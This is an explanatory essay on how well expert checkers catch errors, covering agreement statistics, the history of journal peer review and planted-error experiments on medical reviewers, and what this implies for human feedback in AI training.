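# How well experts catch errors in peer review, exam marking and medicine, and what this implies for human feedback to AI

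## What human raters do in AI training and how error detection is measured

A language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. That training alone produces a poor assistant, so developers train the model further, rewarding good answers to questions and instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people judge which answers are good.

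Raters are people paid to judge AI outputs by score, comparison or written comment, and developers use their verdicts to train or evaluate models. Many raters are specialists. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and experts made up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

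Much of this money pays for raters' ability to notice mistakes. Journals, examination boards and hospitals also depend on experts to catch errors, and researchers in science, education and medicine have measured how often the experts succeed. Some researchers planted errors and counted how many the experts found, some had two people judge the same work, and others compared judgments with facts that emerged later. Their results are the closest thing we have to a track record for expert checking in general, although how much of it applies to AI raters is debatable.

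### How a judgment reaches the model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it responds to questions. Then they collect human judgments and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

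Suppose a lawyer is rating a model's two answers to a question about the deadline for an appeal, and one answer gives the wrong deadline. The lawyer marks which answer is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers can also ask for a separate score for each answer, say from 1 to 5, but Lambert reports that training on comparisons is the common practice. Even when raters can show how strongly they prefer an answer, developers usually keep only which answer they preferred.

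The reward model is itself a language model, adapted to give one number for any answer. Its standard form, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. In the last step, the language model generates many answers to new questions, none of which the lawyer sees. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce answers like those that scored high.

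One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Experts may also write scoring guides, or "rubrics", for teaching and evaluating models, a practice that Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing a bar exam. Another AI model can then apply the guide to each answer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the judge. AI models also supply many of the comparisons. Lambert describes human judgments as noisy with little bias and AI judgments as biased with little noise, and notes that the mix of the two behind the latest models is unknown. Human experts remain important for the hardest questions and for establishing the right answer, where a missed mistake is hardest to discover by other means.

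RLHF depends on human raters recognising good performance when they see it, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists among the method's strong assumptions. The usual argument for this assumption is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. That is plausible, but a comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, and both may be wrong. A lawyer who overlooks a wrong deadline may well prefer the answer that contains it, because that answer is clearer or more complete. Developers seldom publish evidence on how well raters recognise good answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methods sections gave no figures even for how often raters agreed with one another.

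### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

To measure whether a checker notices errors, a researcher needs to know which items contain them. A study's reference standard is whatever it treats as the right answer, such as an error the experimenter planted, the verdict of an expert panel, a test result or an autopsy. Medicine has gone furthest in making researchers state their reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a 30-item reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires authors to say which standard they used and how they applied it. It also covers the cut-off for a positive result and whether the people reading the tests were masked, as *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains. Readers of any error-detection study should want the same information, because an expert panel can miss the same errors as the expert being tested, whereas an experimenter who planted an error already knows it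 is there.

With a reference standard in hand, three quantities describe the situation. Prevalence is the share of items that contain an error. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of the errors present that the checker reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly reports as faulty. Take 1,000 AI answers with a prevalence of 20%, and a rater with a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (The numbers are invented, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

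| | Rater flags | Rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rater flags 10% of the answers, and 60% of the flags are right. Among the 900 answers that pass, 140 (15.6%) are still faulty. If the developer discards every flagged answer, checking lowers the share of faulty answers from 20% to 15.6%. The rater's verdict is correct on 82% of the answers, only two percentage points more than a person would achieve by passing every answer unread.

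The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, and vice versa, because a checker who flags everything detects every error. Both rates also depend on what the researcher counts as reporting an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of it. When an agreement score of 2 or lower counted as reporting an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. A stricter cut-off could only have lowered both figures, even though the experts would have noticed the same things.

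The share of flags that are right also depends on how common errors are. If only 2% of the 1,000 answers are faulty, the same rater catches 6 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 49 sound answers, so 11% of the flags are right, against 60% before. A study in which every document contains errors therefore cannot show how often a checker's flags would be right in ordinary work, where most documents may be sound.

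### Agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Often no reference standard exists, so researchers give the same items to two judges and measure agreement, which is how often their verdicts match. Agreement is popular because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but this is also its weakness. Suppose a second rater with the same two rates checks the same 1,000 answers, and the raters work independently, so that one rater missing a faulty answer doesn't change the chance that the other misses it.

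| | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 18 | 84 | 98 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 2 | 76 | 722 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 160 | 820 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 840 answers, or 84%, yet each misses 70% of the errors. Most of the answers they agree on are sound, but 98 are errors that both missed, more than five times the number that both caught.

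Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Each rater here flags 10% of the answers. Two people who flagged 10% at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the answers. These raters agree on 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

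The same raw agreement can correspond to very different values of kappa. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Two of them agree on 17 recordings, or 85%, and their kappa is 0.69. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on only 52% by chance.

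For two independent raters with the same rates there is a compact formula. Write p for prevalence, d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and q for the share of items that each rater flags:

kappa = p(1 − p)(d − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

Kappa depends on both the raters' skill and the mix of answers they judge. At a prevalence of 2%, the raters in the example agree on 90% of the answers, but their kappa drops to 0.02 even though their skill has not changed. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is very common or where a judge strongly favours one verdict. Researchers also disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, which they cannot observe directly. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes the criticism of the usual version, Cohen's kappa,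 and the rise of an alternative by Gwet, which has also been criticised. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against stock labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" for a given kappa, and they recommend reporting several measures together with how often each judge gave a positive verdict.

When judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between judges or random error. For yes-or-no verdicts on many items, kappa is very close to the ICC, so the two raters in the example would also have an ICC of about 0.11. The ICC has a consistency version, which ignores constant differences between judges, and an absolute-agreement version, which counts them. If one judge always scores exactly one point below another, the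 consistency version is 1 and the absolute-agreement version is lower. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, interpret a gap between the two versions as a sign of systematic bias.

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use a common rubric to score 360 answers by four language models to invented messages about mental health. Agreement between the psychiatrists, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight factors, below a usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each was applying a coherent view of good care, with one putting safety first and another the patient's engagement. An average of the three scores would therefore not represent any one professional view of a good answer, and the low agreement does not prove that any of the psychiatrists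 overlooked something.

Agreement and accuracy are different measurements, and the worked example shows how much they can differ. If an answer is either faulty or sound, exactly one rater is wrong whenever two raters disagree, so the 160 disagreements account for 160 wrong verdicts. But the two raters made 360 wrong verdicts in total. The other 200 come from the 100 cases where both were wrong, which can't be detected by counting disagreements.

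Higher agreement also does not always mean better checking. If the second rater reaches exactly the same verdicts as the first, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, but the detection rate is still 30%. The independent pair finds more errors, since at least one of them catches 102 of the 200, or 51%, but it also raises more false alarms. Adding checkers does little to catch shared misses, which are errors that most checkers overlook for the same reason. Low agreement can also be hard to interpret. In the obstetric example, one of the five obstetricians calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, and leaving that person out raises average agreement between pairs from 73% to 88%. The data do not show whether this obstetrician is too easily alarmed or sees something that the other four miss.

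### The kinds of study

Researchers have approached expert checking with several designs, and what each can measure depends largely on its reference standard:

- Experiments with planted errors in manuscripts measure the detection rate of reviewers against a list that the experimenter wrote.
- The same tests on language models measure how many of the planted errors a machine reports and, where sound text is included, its false alarms.
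- Studies of errors in published papers count mistakes that got past review, without the number that review stopped.
- Trials of checklists, statistical reviewers and other aids measure how much the aid changes what reviewers find or how good their reports are.
- Duplicate review of the same work measures agreement between reviewers or committees.
- Repeated marking of exams, essays and proofs measures agreement between markers, and also accuracy where the answer is demonstrably right or wrong.
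- Clinical second opinions measure discordance, a difference between two clinicians' diagnoses of the same patient; only a reference standard can turn this into a count of diagnostic errors, meaning diagnoses that were wrong, missed or late.
- Reading tests in radiology and pathology measure detection and false alarms on images or slides with a known answer, or with one that an expert panel agreed on.

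## What journal peer review was set up to do

When a journal receives a manuscript, the editor usually sends it to a few experts in the author's field and uses their reports to help decide whether to publish it. This process is called peer review, and the experts are called reviewers or referees. They often miss major errors, as Aczel, Barwich and colleagues note in *The present and future of peer review* (2025). Some critics conclude that peer review fails at its job. Others reply that it was never meant to find errors, which is partly a claim about history.

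### Referees at the Royal Society

Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, founded the *Philosophical Transactions*, the longest-running scientific journal, in 1665. He chose the contents himself and seldom consulted anyone else. Many accounts still date peer review to the journal's founding. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this story to an influential sociology paper of 1971 and calls it mostly incorrect.

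The Royal Society took charge of the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1752, after the botanist John Hill had embarrassed it by mocking the journal's weakest papers. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, used the Society's archive to reconstruct what followed. A committee voted on each paper by secret ballot, based on an abstract and, officially, without discussion. In the decades around 1800, about 65% of the papers read at meetings were published, so the committee mostly weeded out unsuitable papers. Until 1957, the Society printed a notice at the front of every part of the journal declining to answer "for the certainty of the facts, or propriety of the reasonings", which it left to the author.

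Written reports became routine in 1832. Two fellows had attacked the committee in print in 1830, and one of them, the physician Augustus Bozzi Granville, argued that science had grown too specialised for 21 people to judge all of it. William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar, proposed that two fellows report on each paper and that the Society publish their reports. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock were the first to try this, but they disagreed so strongly about the paper they were reviewing that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon settled for separate, confidential reports.

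Referees who favoured a paper tended to praise its scope, originality and significance. Referees also helped the Society control costs, since papers in the *Transactions* were long and expensively illustrated. From the 1890s the Society asked them whether a paper could be shorter or have fewer pictures, and from 1907 it told them the estimated cost. Moxham and Fyfe conclude that the Society's committees and referees were only intermittently concerned with whether research was reliable.

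This is good evidence that error detection was not the main purpose, but it does not show that referees ignored errors. According to *What was the function of early peer review?*, a University of St Andrews essay written to accompany Moxham and Fyfe's article, referees pointed out logical flaws and errors of fact. The 1752 notice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it limited what the Society would vouch for, and an institution can refuse to guarantee a paper even if its referees have checked it line by line.

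The referees could also wrongly reject good work. In 1845 they rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. The paper stayed in the archive until 1892, when Lord Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, had it published. Rayleigh thought that a learned society naturally hesitates to print anything of uncertain value, and that unknown authors with speculative work should publish elsewhere.

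### Journals without referees, and Einstein's quarrel

Elsewhere, many editors decided alone. When the French Academy of Sciences founded its *Comptes rendus* in 1835, it chose not to use outside reports because it wanted to publish quickly. *Nature* had no systematic refereeing until 1973, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018), an interview with Baldwin. In Germany, the *Annalen der Physik* rejected no more than 5–10% of submissions in the early twentieth century. Max Planck, one of its editors, preferred to be too gentle with a strange opinion rather than suppress it. He was in effect accepting that many errors would be missed so that few sound papers would be wrongly rejected, which is defensible if readers can judge for themselves.

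In 1936 Albert Einstein, who had made his career under the German system, and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Kennefick (2005), in *Einstein Versus the Physical Review*, pieced together what happened from letters and the journal's logbook. The editor, John Tate, kept the paper for a month and then sent it to the cosmologist Howard Percy Robertson, who wrote ten pages of comments. Einstein and Rosen had found that their equations for the waves broke down at certain points, and they took this as proof that the waves were impossible. Robertson saw that their choice of coordinates caused the breakdown, much as longitude breaks down at the North Pole although nothing is wrong with the Earth there. The difficulty went away in cylindrical coordinates.

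Einstein withdrew the paper, telling Tate that he and Rosen "had not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed". He had some reason to be surprised, because according to the logbook, Tate had apparently published two of their earlier papers without a referee. One was their paper with Boris Podolsky on quantum mechanics, which went to press the day after it arrived. A second journal accepted the gravitational-wave paper in its original form. Einstein reversed its conclusion only at the proof stage, after he had found a mistake himself and Robertson had gone over the argument with Einstein's new assistant.

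In 1936 the referee, Robertson, found a fundamental error from the manuscript alone, but another journal accepted the same paper with the error in it. In his covering letter to Tate, Robertson wrote that it would still be reasonable to publish the paper with only some typographical slips corrected, because he was certain it would stimulate work on gravitational waves. If he had simply recommended publication, anyone who saw only that recommendation would have concluded that he had missed the error.

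### How review became a mark of quality

The idea that referees guard the whole scientific literature dates from the late nineteenth century, when scientists had begun to complain that there were too many papers and that too many were terrible. The physiologist Michael Foster called the terrible ones "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science". Even so, refereeing remained optional for decades. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) explains that before the Cold War, a journal without referees did not seem less scientific than one that used them. *Physical Review* made refereeing its official policy for all papers only in the 1960s.

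Peer review changed after 1945 partly because submissions multiplied and editors could no longer read everything or understand all of it. Baldwin gives more weight to politics in explaining why review became a test of scientific respectability. US government spending on science had grown 25-fold by 1953, and in the economic crisis of the 1970s some members of Congress began to ask what the country was getting for the money. Senator William Proxmire ridiculed individual grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, including one to study why people, rats and monkeys clench their jaws under stress. Congressman John Conlan accused the NSF of ignoring its own referees and demanded their names and full reports.

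At six days of House subcommittee hearings in July 1975, nearly every witness defended review by fellow experts as essential to science. The NSF agreed to give referees' opinions more weight and to show applicants the full reports, but it kept the referees anonymous, and proposals for closer congressional control failed. The hearings were about grants, but American scientists came to expect expert review from journals too. According to Harvard University's *Peer review* (2016), the historian Alex Csiszar sees a wider pattern in which refereeing has changed most when the public standing of science was being renegotiated.

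In 1989 the editors of *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, complained that Americans expected far too much of peer review and said that at their journal "reviewers are advisers not decision makers". But they began to use more referees because they feared losing American authors. The public promise that review separates good science from bad thus owed much to a dispute over who should control public money. A 2011 House of Commons report still found little solid evidence that review worked.

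### The tasks reviewers have now

*No time for that now!* (2021), a study of reviewing during the Covid-19 pandemic, says peer review was traditionally expected to select manuscripts for the limited space in a printed journal and to improve them through feedback. It is now also expected to detect fraud, give all authors a fair chance, and rank published results by the prestige of the journal.

Many journals ask reviewers to judge a paper's importance and check its methods at the same time, although these are separate tasks. Selective journals sometimes ask for reviewers' views on a paper's "impact" or "novelty", often without defining these terms, according to *Symbolic scarcity and epistemic waste* (2026). *PLOS ONE*, an online journal founded in 2006 and free of the limits of print, asks reviewers to assess only whether the research is sound, including its methods, results and reporting,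 and leaves readers to decide whether it matters (Horbach and Halffman, *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, 2018). For a registered report, reviewers examine the research question and proposed method before the researchers have collected any data.

Some checking has moved to specialists and software. Since the 1960s several journals, mainly in medicine and psychology, have used separate statistical reviewers, although a 1985 survey found that few journals gave statistics special attention. Editorial staff now use software to check for copied text and, at some journals, manipulated images. Horbach and Halffman therefore distinguish the review process, which includes these checks, from the work of the individual reviewer. When a journal publishes a fraudulent paper, the reviewer may have had no means of detecting the fraud.

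They also describe a disagreement about what a published paper is. If it is a report from one researcher to others, an interesting mistake may be worth printing, as Robertson thought in 1936. Increasingly, people expect the literature to be a database of established knowledge, in which every error is a defect.

### Does the purpose excuse the missed errors?

Scientists now describe catching errors as part of peer review's purpose, which gives some support to those who count missed errors as failures. Aczel and colleagues include correcting errors among its aims. In *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers of medical manuscripts, Mayden (2012) describes a process that filters out misleading and inaccurate work, and advises reviewers to consider whether the information is accurate and valid. Journals and authors also benefit from the public's belief that someone has checked the work.

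Defenders of peer review point out that reviewers usually see a manuscript without the raw data, so they cannot tell a real patient from a plausible invented one. Editors also ask reviewers for a recommendation with reasons, rather than a complete list of faults. Suppose a researcher plants ten serious errors in a manuscript, and a reviewer finds one, decides that it is fatal, recommends rejection and stops reading. The reviewer has detected only 10% of the errors but has done what the editor needed. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, said that passing review means only that "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major ...".

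Eisen's description is modest about what review achieves, but it assumes that reviewers are looking for major problems, as do *PLOS ONE*'s criteria. That journal asks reviewers only about soundness, so a reviewer who overlooks a serious flaw in the method can't claim to have been asked about importance instead. In her guide, Mayden calls review inept at identifying fraudulent manuscripts but still expects reviewers to look for inaccuracy. The history doesn't support the defence either. What the Royal Society wanted from its referees in 1832 has little bearing on what a medical journal may expect today, and by 1957 a Society official was telling librarians that good refereeing maintained the quality of the science the Society published.

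The argument that reviewers stop at a fatal flaw is better, and researchers can test it. If reviewers report few errors because one was enough to reject the paper, most reviewers with short lists should recommend rejection. The argument does not cover those who recommend publication. Robertson is a reminder that some of these reviewers may have noticed a flaw and tolerated it, so a careful study needs both the recommendation and the written comments.

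Given the purpose of peer review, a reviewer can be excused for missing well-made fabrications, or for rejecting a paper without listing everything wrong with it, but not for recommending publication without noticing that the method described in the manuscript cannot support the conclusion. Aczel and colleagues observe that the success of review is hard to evaluate while people disagree about its function. That is true of review as a whole, but a detection rate measures only the share of errors that reviewers catch, and readers who treat a reviewed paper as a checked one need to know that share whatever the journal intended.

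Unlike a journal reviewer, a rater whom an AI developer hires to find errors has no reason to stop at the first serious mistake, so reviewers' detection rates may understate what such a rater would catch. The size of the difference would have to be measured, since clear instructions don't give anyone the knowledge or the time to spot a mistake. Many raters, however, only choose between two answers, which is closer to the reviewer's task. If a lawyer notices that both answers give the wrong deadline for an appeal, the recorded choice doesn't show it.

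## Experiments that planted errors in manuscripts

In the 1990s several medical journals began testing their reviewers with manuscripts that contained deliberate errors. In the larger experiments, the average reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the major errors. In one later experiment with subtler errors, the average was below a fifth.

### How many errors reviewers reported

Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British general medical journal, had accepted. They sent the altered paper to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

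The experiment tested whether reviewers check papers better when they don't know who wrote them or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference. Reviewers who didn't see the authors' names found an average of 1.7 weaknesses if they signed and 2.1 if they did not, while those who saw the names found 1.8 and 1.9 respectively. Hiding the names may still have made reviewers more lenient, even though they found about as many weaknesses. Their odds of recommending rejection were about half those of reviewers who saw the names, although the margin of error just included no effect.

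In the same year, Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, described a test with an entirely fictitious paper. It reported a placebo-controlled trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 responded. Most gave a clear recommendation:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
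|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Overall, these reviewers found 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Most of them (68%) did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions, which is hard to explain by a lack of specialist knowledge.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) first reported the largest experiment, a trial of training for *BMJ* reviewers, in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published papers, each describing a randomised trial of ways to organise clinical work, such as keeping medical records. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and any mention of the location, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Of the 1,256 reviewers they considered, about half agreed to take part. The reviewers received the journal's standard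 guidance and had three weeks for each paper. They were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study.

Counting the errors a reviewer caught takes judgment, because the reviewer may only hint at a problem. Two researchers therefore read every review without knowing who wrote it or whether the reviewer had been trained. Their counts of major errors agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.91), so careless scoring can't explain the results.

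*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed the reviews of 607 participants in more detail. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The slight rise does not show that practice helped, because by the second paper two of the three groups had received training and some of the weaker reviewers had left. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued. On the second paper, the reviewers without training found only 2.13 (24%).

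Reviewers also differed a good deal from one another. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing and peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, and that the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of reporting each of the nine errors, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4. The wider spread suggests that some reviewers were more skilled than others, tried harder, or wrote down more of what they saw.

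Journals usually consult more than one reviewer, which helps but still leaves many errors unreported. Two independent reviewers with the average detection rate on the first paper would together report at most 49% of the major errors, and three would report at most 64%. These are upper limits because they assume that all nine errors are equally hard to find. If some are easier than others, the second and third reviewers will often find the same easy ones as the first.

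### Which errors they found and missed

In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance is supposed to decide which patients receive which treatment. If staff can predict or influence the choice, healthier patients may end up in one group, and a difference in outcomes may then have nothing to do with the treatment. This is one of the first problems that courses on clinical trials teach people to look for, so it is not surprising that reviewers reported it most often.

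Reviewers were worse at spotting major errors about the study's context, and Schroter and colleagues specifically warn editors about these. One plausible reason is that a reader can often find a fault in the method by reading the methods section closely, but needs knowledge from outside the manuscript to judge the study's context. If so, different reviewers are likely to miss the same errors of context.

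Many reviewers missed even the best-known error, the biased randomisation. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors in general. Part of this gap is to be expected, since finding a serious flaw is a reason to reject a paper. At least 30% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper, and more than 60% of those did not mention the biased randomisation. So more than 18% of all the reviewers neither recommended rejection nor reported the flaw. Revising the paper could not have fixed this flaw, because patients cannot be randomised again after a trial has ended.

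Reviewers were better at reaching the right verdict than at identifying the errors that justified it. In Baxt and colleagues' study, only 15 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to accept the paper, although the average reviewer had missed about two-thirds of its major errors. In the *BMJ* trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper after finding an average of about two errors in it. One serious error is enough to justify rejection, so reviewers can miss most of the errors and still often reach the right verdict. However, the experimenters had made every manuscript bad enough to reject, so a reviewer who rejects everything would have got every verdict right.

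### What training changed

After the first paper, the *BMJ* researchers gave one group of reviewers a full day of training in person, posted a self-taught package to a second group, and gave a third no training. Both kinds of training covered what the editors want from a review and how to critically appraise a randomised trial. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after the second.

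| | Self-taught | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in paper 2 | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found in paper 3 | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |
| Recommended rejecting paper 2 | 92% | 84% | 76% |

On the second paper, self-taught reviewers found on average one more major error than untrained reviewers, or 35% of the major errors rather than 24%. Reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop did no better than the self-taught group, who had received a training package in the post. By the third paper, the lead over the untrained group had shrunk to about two-thirds of an error for the self-taught group and half an error for the workshop group. After adjusting for how the groups had done on the first paper, Schroter and colleagues could no longer distinguish these differences from chance.

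Both trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so the table does not support the idea that they forgot what they had learned. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved by more. Reviewing two flawed papers may have taught that group something, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier for someone without training to spot. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because everyone reviewed the papers in the same order.

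Editors also scored each review for quality on a five-point scale. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 would matter to an editor. On the second paper the self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the untrained group, and by the third paper the groups no longer differed significantly. Of the participants who gave an opinion after the workshops, 81% had expected their reviews to improve.

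The training had a more lasting effect on recommendations. The self-taught group was still more likely than the untrained group to recommend rejecting the third paper (91% compared with 74%). Rejection was the right recommendation for all three papers, so this counts in favour of training, unless the reviewers had simply become harsher.

The trial tested only short courses. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. However, people who choose such training may already have been more careful readers. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has since examined 10 studies of training for reviewers and concluded that such training may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

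### How a paper's conclusion affects the checking

Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, and his team tested whether reviewers check a paper less carefully when it reports a positive result. They invented a well-designed randomised trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spinal surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half also received antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. The team wrote one version of the manuscript in which one treatment worked better than the other, and a second in which there was no clear difference. The rest of the text was identical, including five subtle errors.

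The choice of topic mattered because reviewers could have had a good reason to prefer the positive result if it had been more useful to doctors. But surgeons were debating which of the two treatments to use, so Leopold expected both results to be equally relevant to patient care, according to Science News' *Journal bias*.

In 2008 and 2009 the team randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals to one of the two versions, and 210 returned a review. Those who read the positive version found an average of 0.41 of the five errors (8%), compared with 0.85 (17%) for those who read the no-difference version. The first group also gave the methods section a higher score, 8.24 against 7.53, although it was identical in both versions. They were also more likely to recommend publication (97.3% against 80.0%).

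The preference for positive results was much clearer at one journal than at the other. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 71% recommended publishing the other. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%. According to Science News, that gap could be due to chance. The high rates of recommendation reflect less badly on reviewers here than they would for the *BMJ* papers, because the trial was well designed apart from the planted errors.

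The difference in detection has at least two possible explanations. Reviewers may read less critically when they welcome a result, and so miss errors. Or they may notice the same errors in both versions but mention them more often when they need reasons to reject the paper. The methods scores favour the first explanation, because reviewers were rating the methods directly and had no need to justify anything, though a reviewer who wants the paper published might also be generous with the score. Reviewers might reasonably take extra care with the no-difference version, since a trial that is too small or badly run can easily miss a real difference, but that doesn't justify finding half as many errors in the other version.

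An earlier Scandinavian experiment found a similar effect of language. Nylenna and colleagues (1994) had reviewers read two flawed manuscripts either in English or in their own language. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal* who took part in the research, told Science News that reviewers overwhelmingly rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the statistical and other minor errors he had planted in it. English may have made the work seem more important because it is the language of the leading medical journals. Reading in a foreign language also takes effort, which leaves less attention for checking, and a reader who notices fewer errors will think better of a paper.

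Both experiments planted the same errors in two versions of the same manuscript. Comparing the versions gives a more secure finding than any single detection rate, which depends on how hard the planted errors are to catch. Random assignment in Leopold's experiment also makes it unlikely that one version went to much better reviewers. A fixed detection rate for "the expert reviewer" is a simplification, because the same reviewers may catch twice as many errors in a paper whose conclusion impresses them less.

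### Did reviewers notice more than they reported?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, explained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* why she did not list all the errors in a *BMJ* test paper she had reviewed. The paper contained eight planted errors and was apparently the one that Godlee and colleagues used, but she did not know that it was part of an experiment. She recalled telling the *BMJ* that the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of the flaws and offered to take a closer look if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. She was sure that many other reviewers had also chosen to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get on with their own work.

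Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper. This is a serious objection to using the figures to measure what experts notice.

But in both the *BMJ* trial and the migraine experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most errors, contrary to what the objection predicts. In the migraine experiment, those who recommended acceptance reported the fewest. Reviewers who recommend revision have good reason to be thorough, because the authors will need to know what to fix. Yet the 67 who did so for the migraine paper listed only 30% of its major errors.

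The migraine figures give an upper limit on how much stopping early could matter. The 82 reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision reported 27% of the major errors on average. If they reported everything they noticed, and all 117 who recommended rejection noticed all ten major errors but were too busy to list them, the average reviewer noticed about 70% of the errors, compared with the 34% reported. The true figure must lie between the two, and is probably much nearer 34%, because it is hard to believe that every reviewer who recommended rejection noticed all ten. Reviewers who recommended revision could also have noticed an error and thought it too small to mention, but that is less plausible for a major error.

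The average also looks poor compared with Greenhalgh's own report. She deliberately stopped early, but if the three flaws she listed were among the eight planted ones, she still reported one more than the average reviewer. According to Richard Smith, the *BMJ*'s editor at the time, no reviewer found more than five.

Stopping early affects the comparisons between groups less than the detection rates themselves. If reviewers in every group stop at the same point, the detection rates are too low, but the differences between them are still informative. In the training trial, stopping may have hidden part of the benefit, because the trained reviewers recommended rejection more often and so more of them had a reason to stop listing errors. In Leopold's experiment, too, reviewers of the no-difference version recommended against publication more often, yet they still reported more errors.

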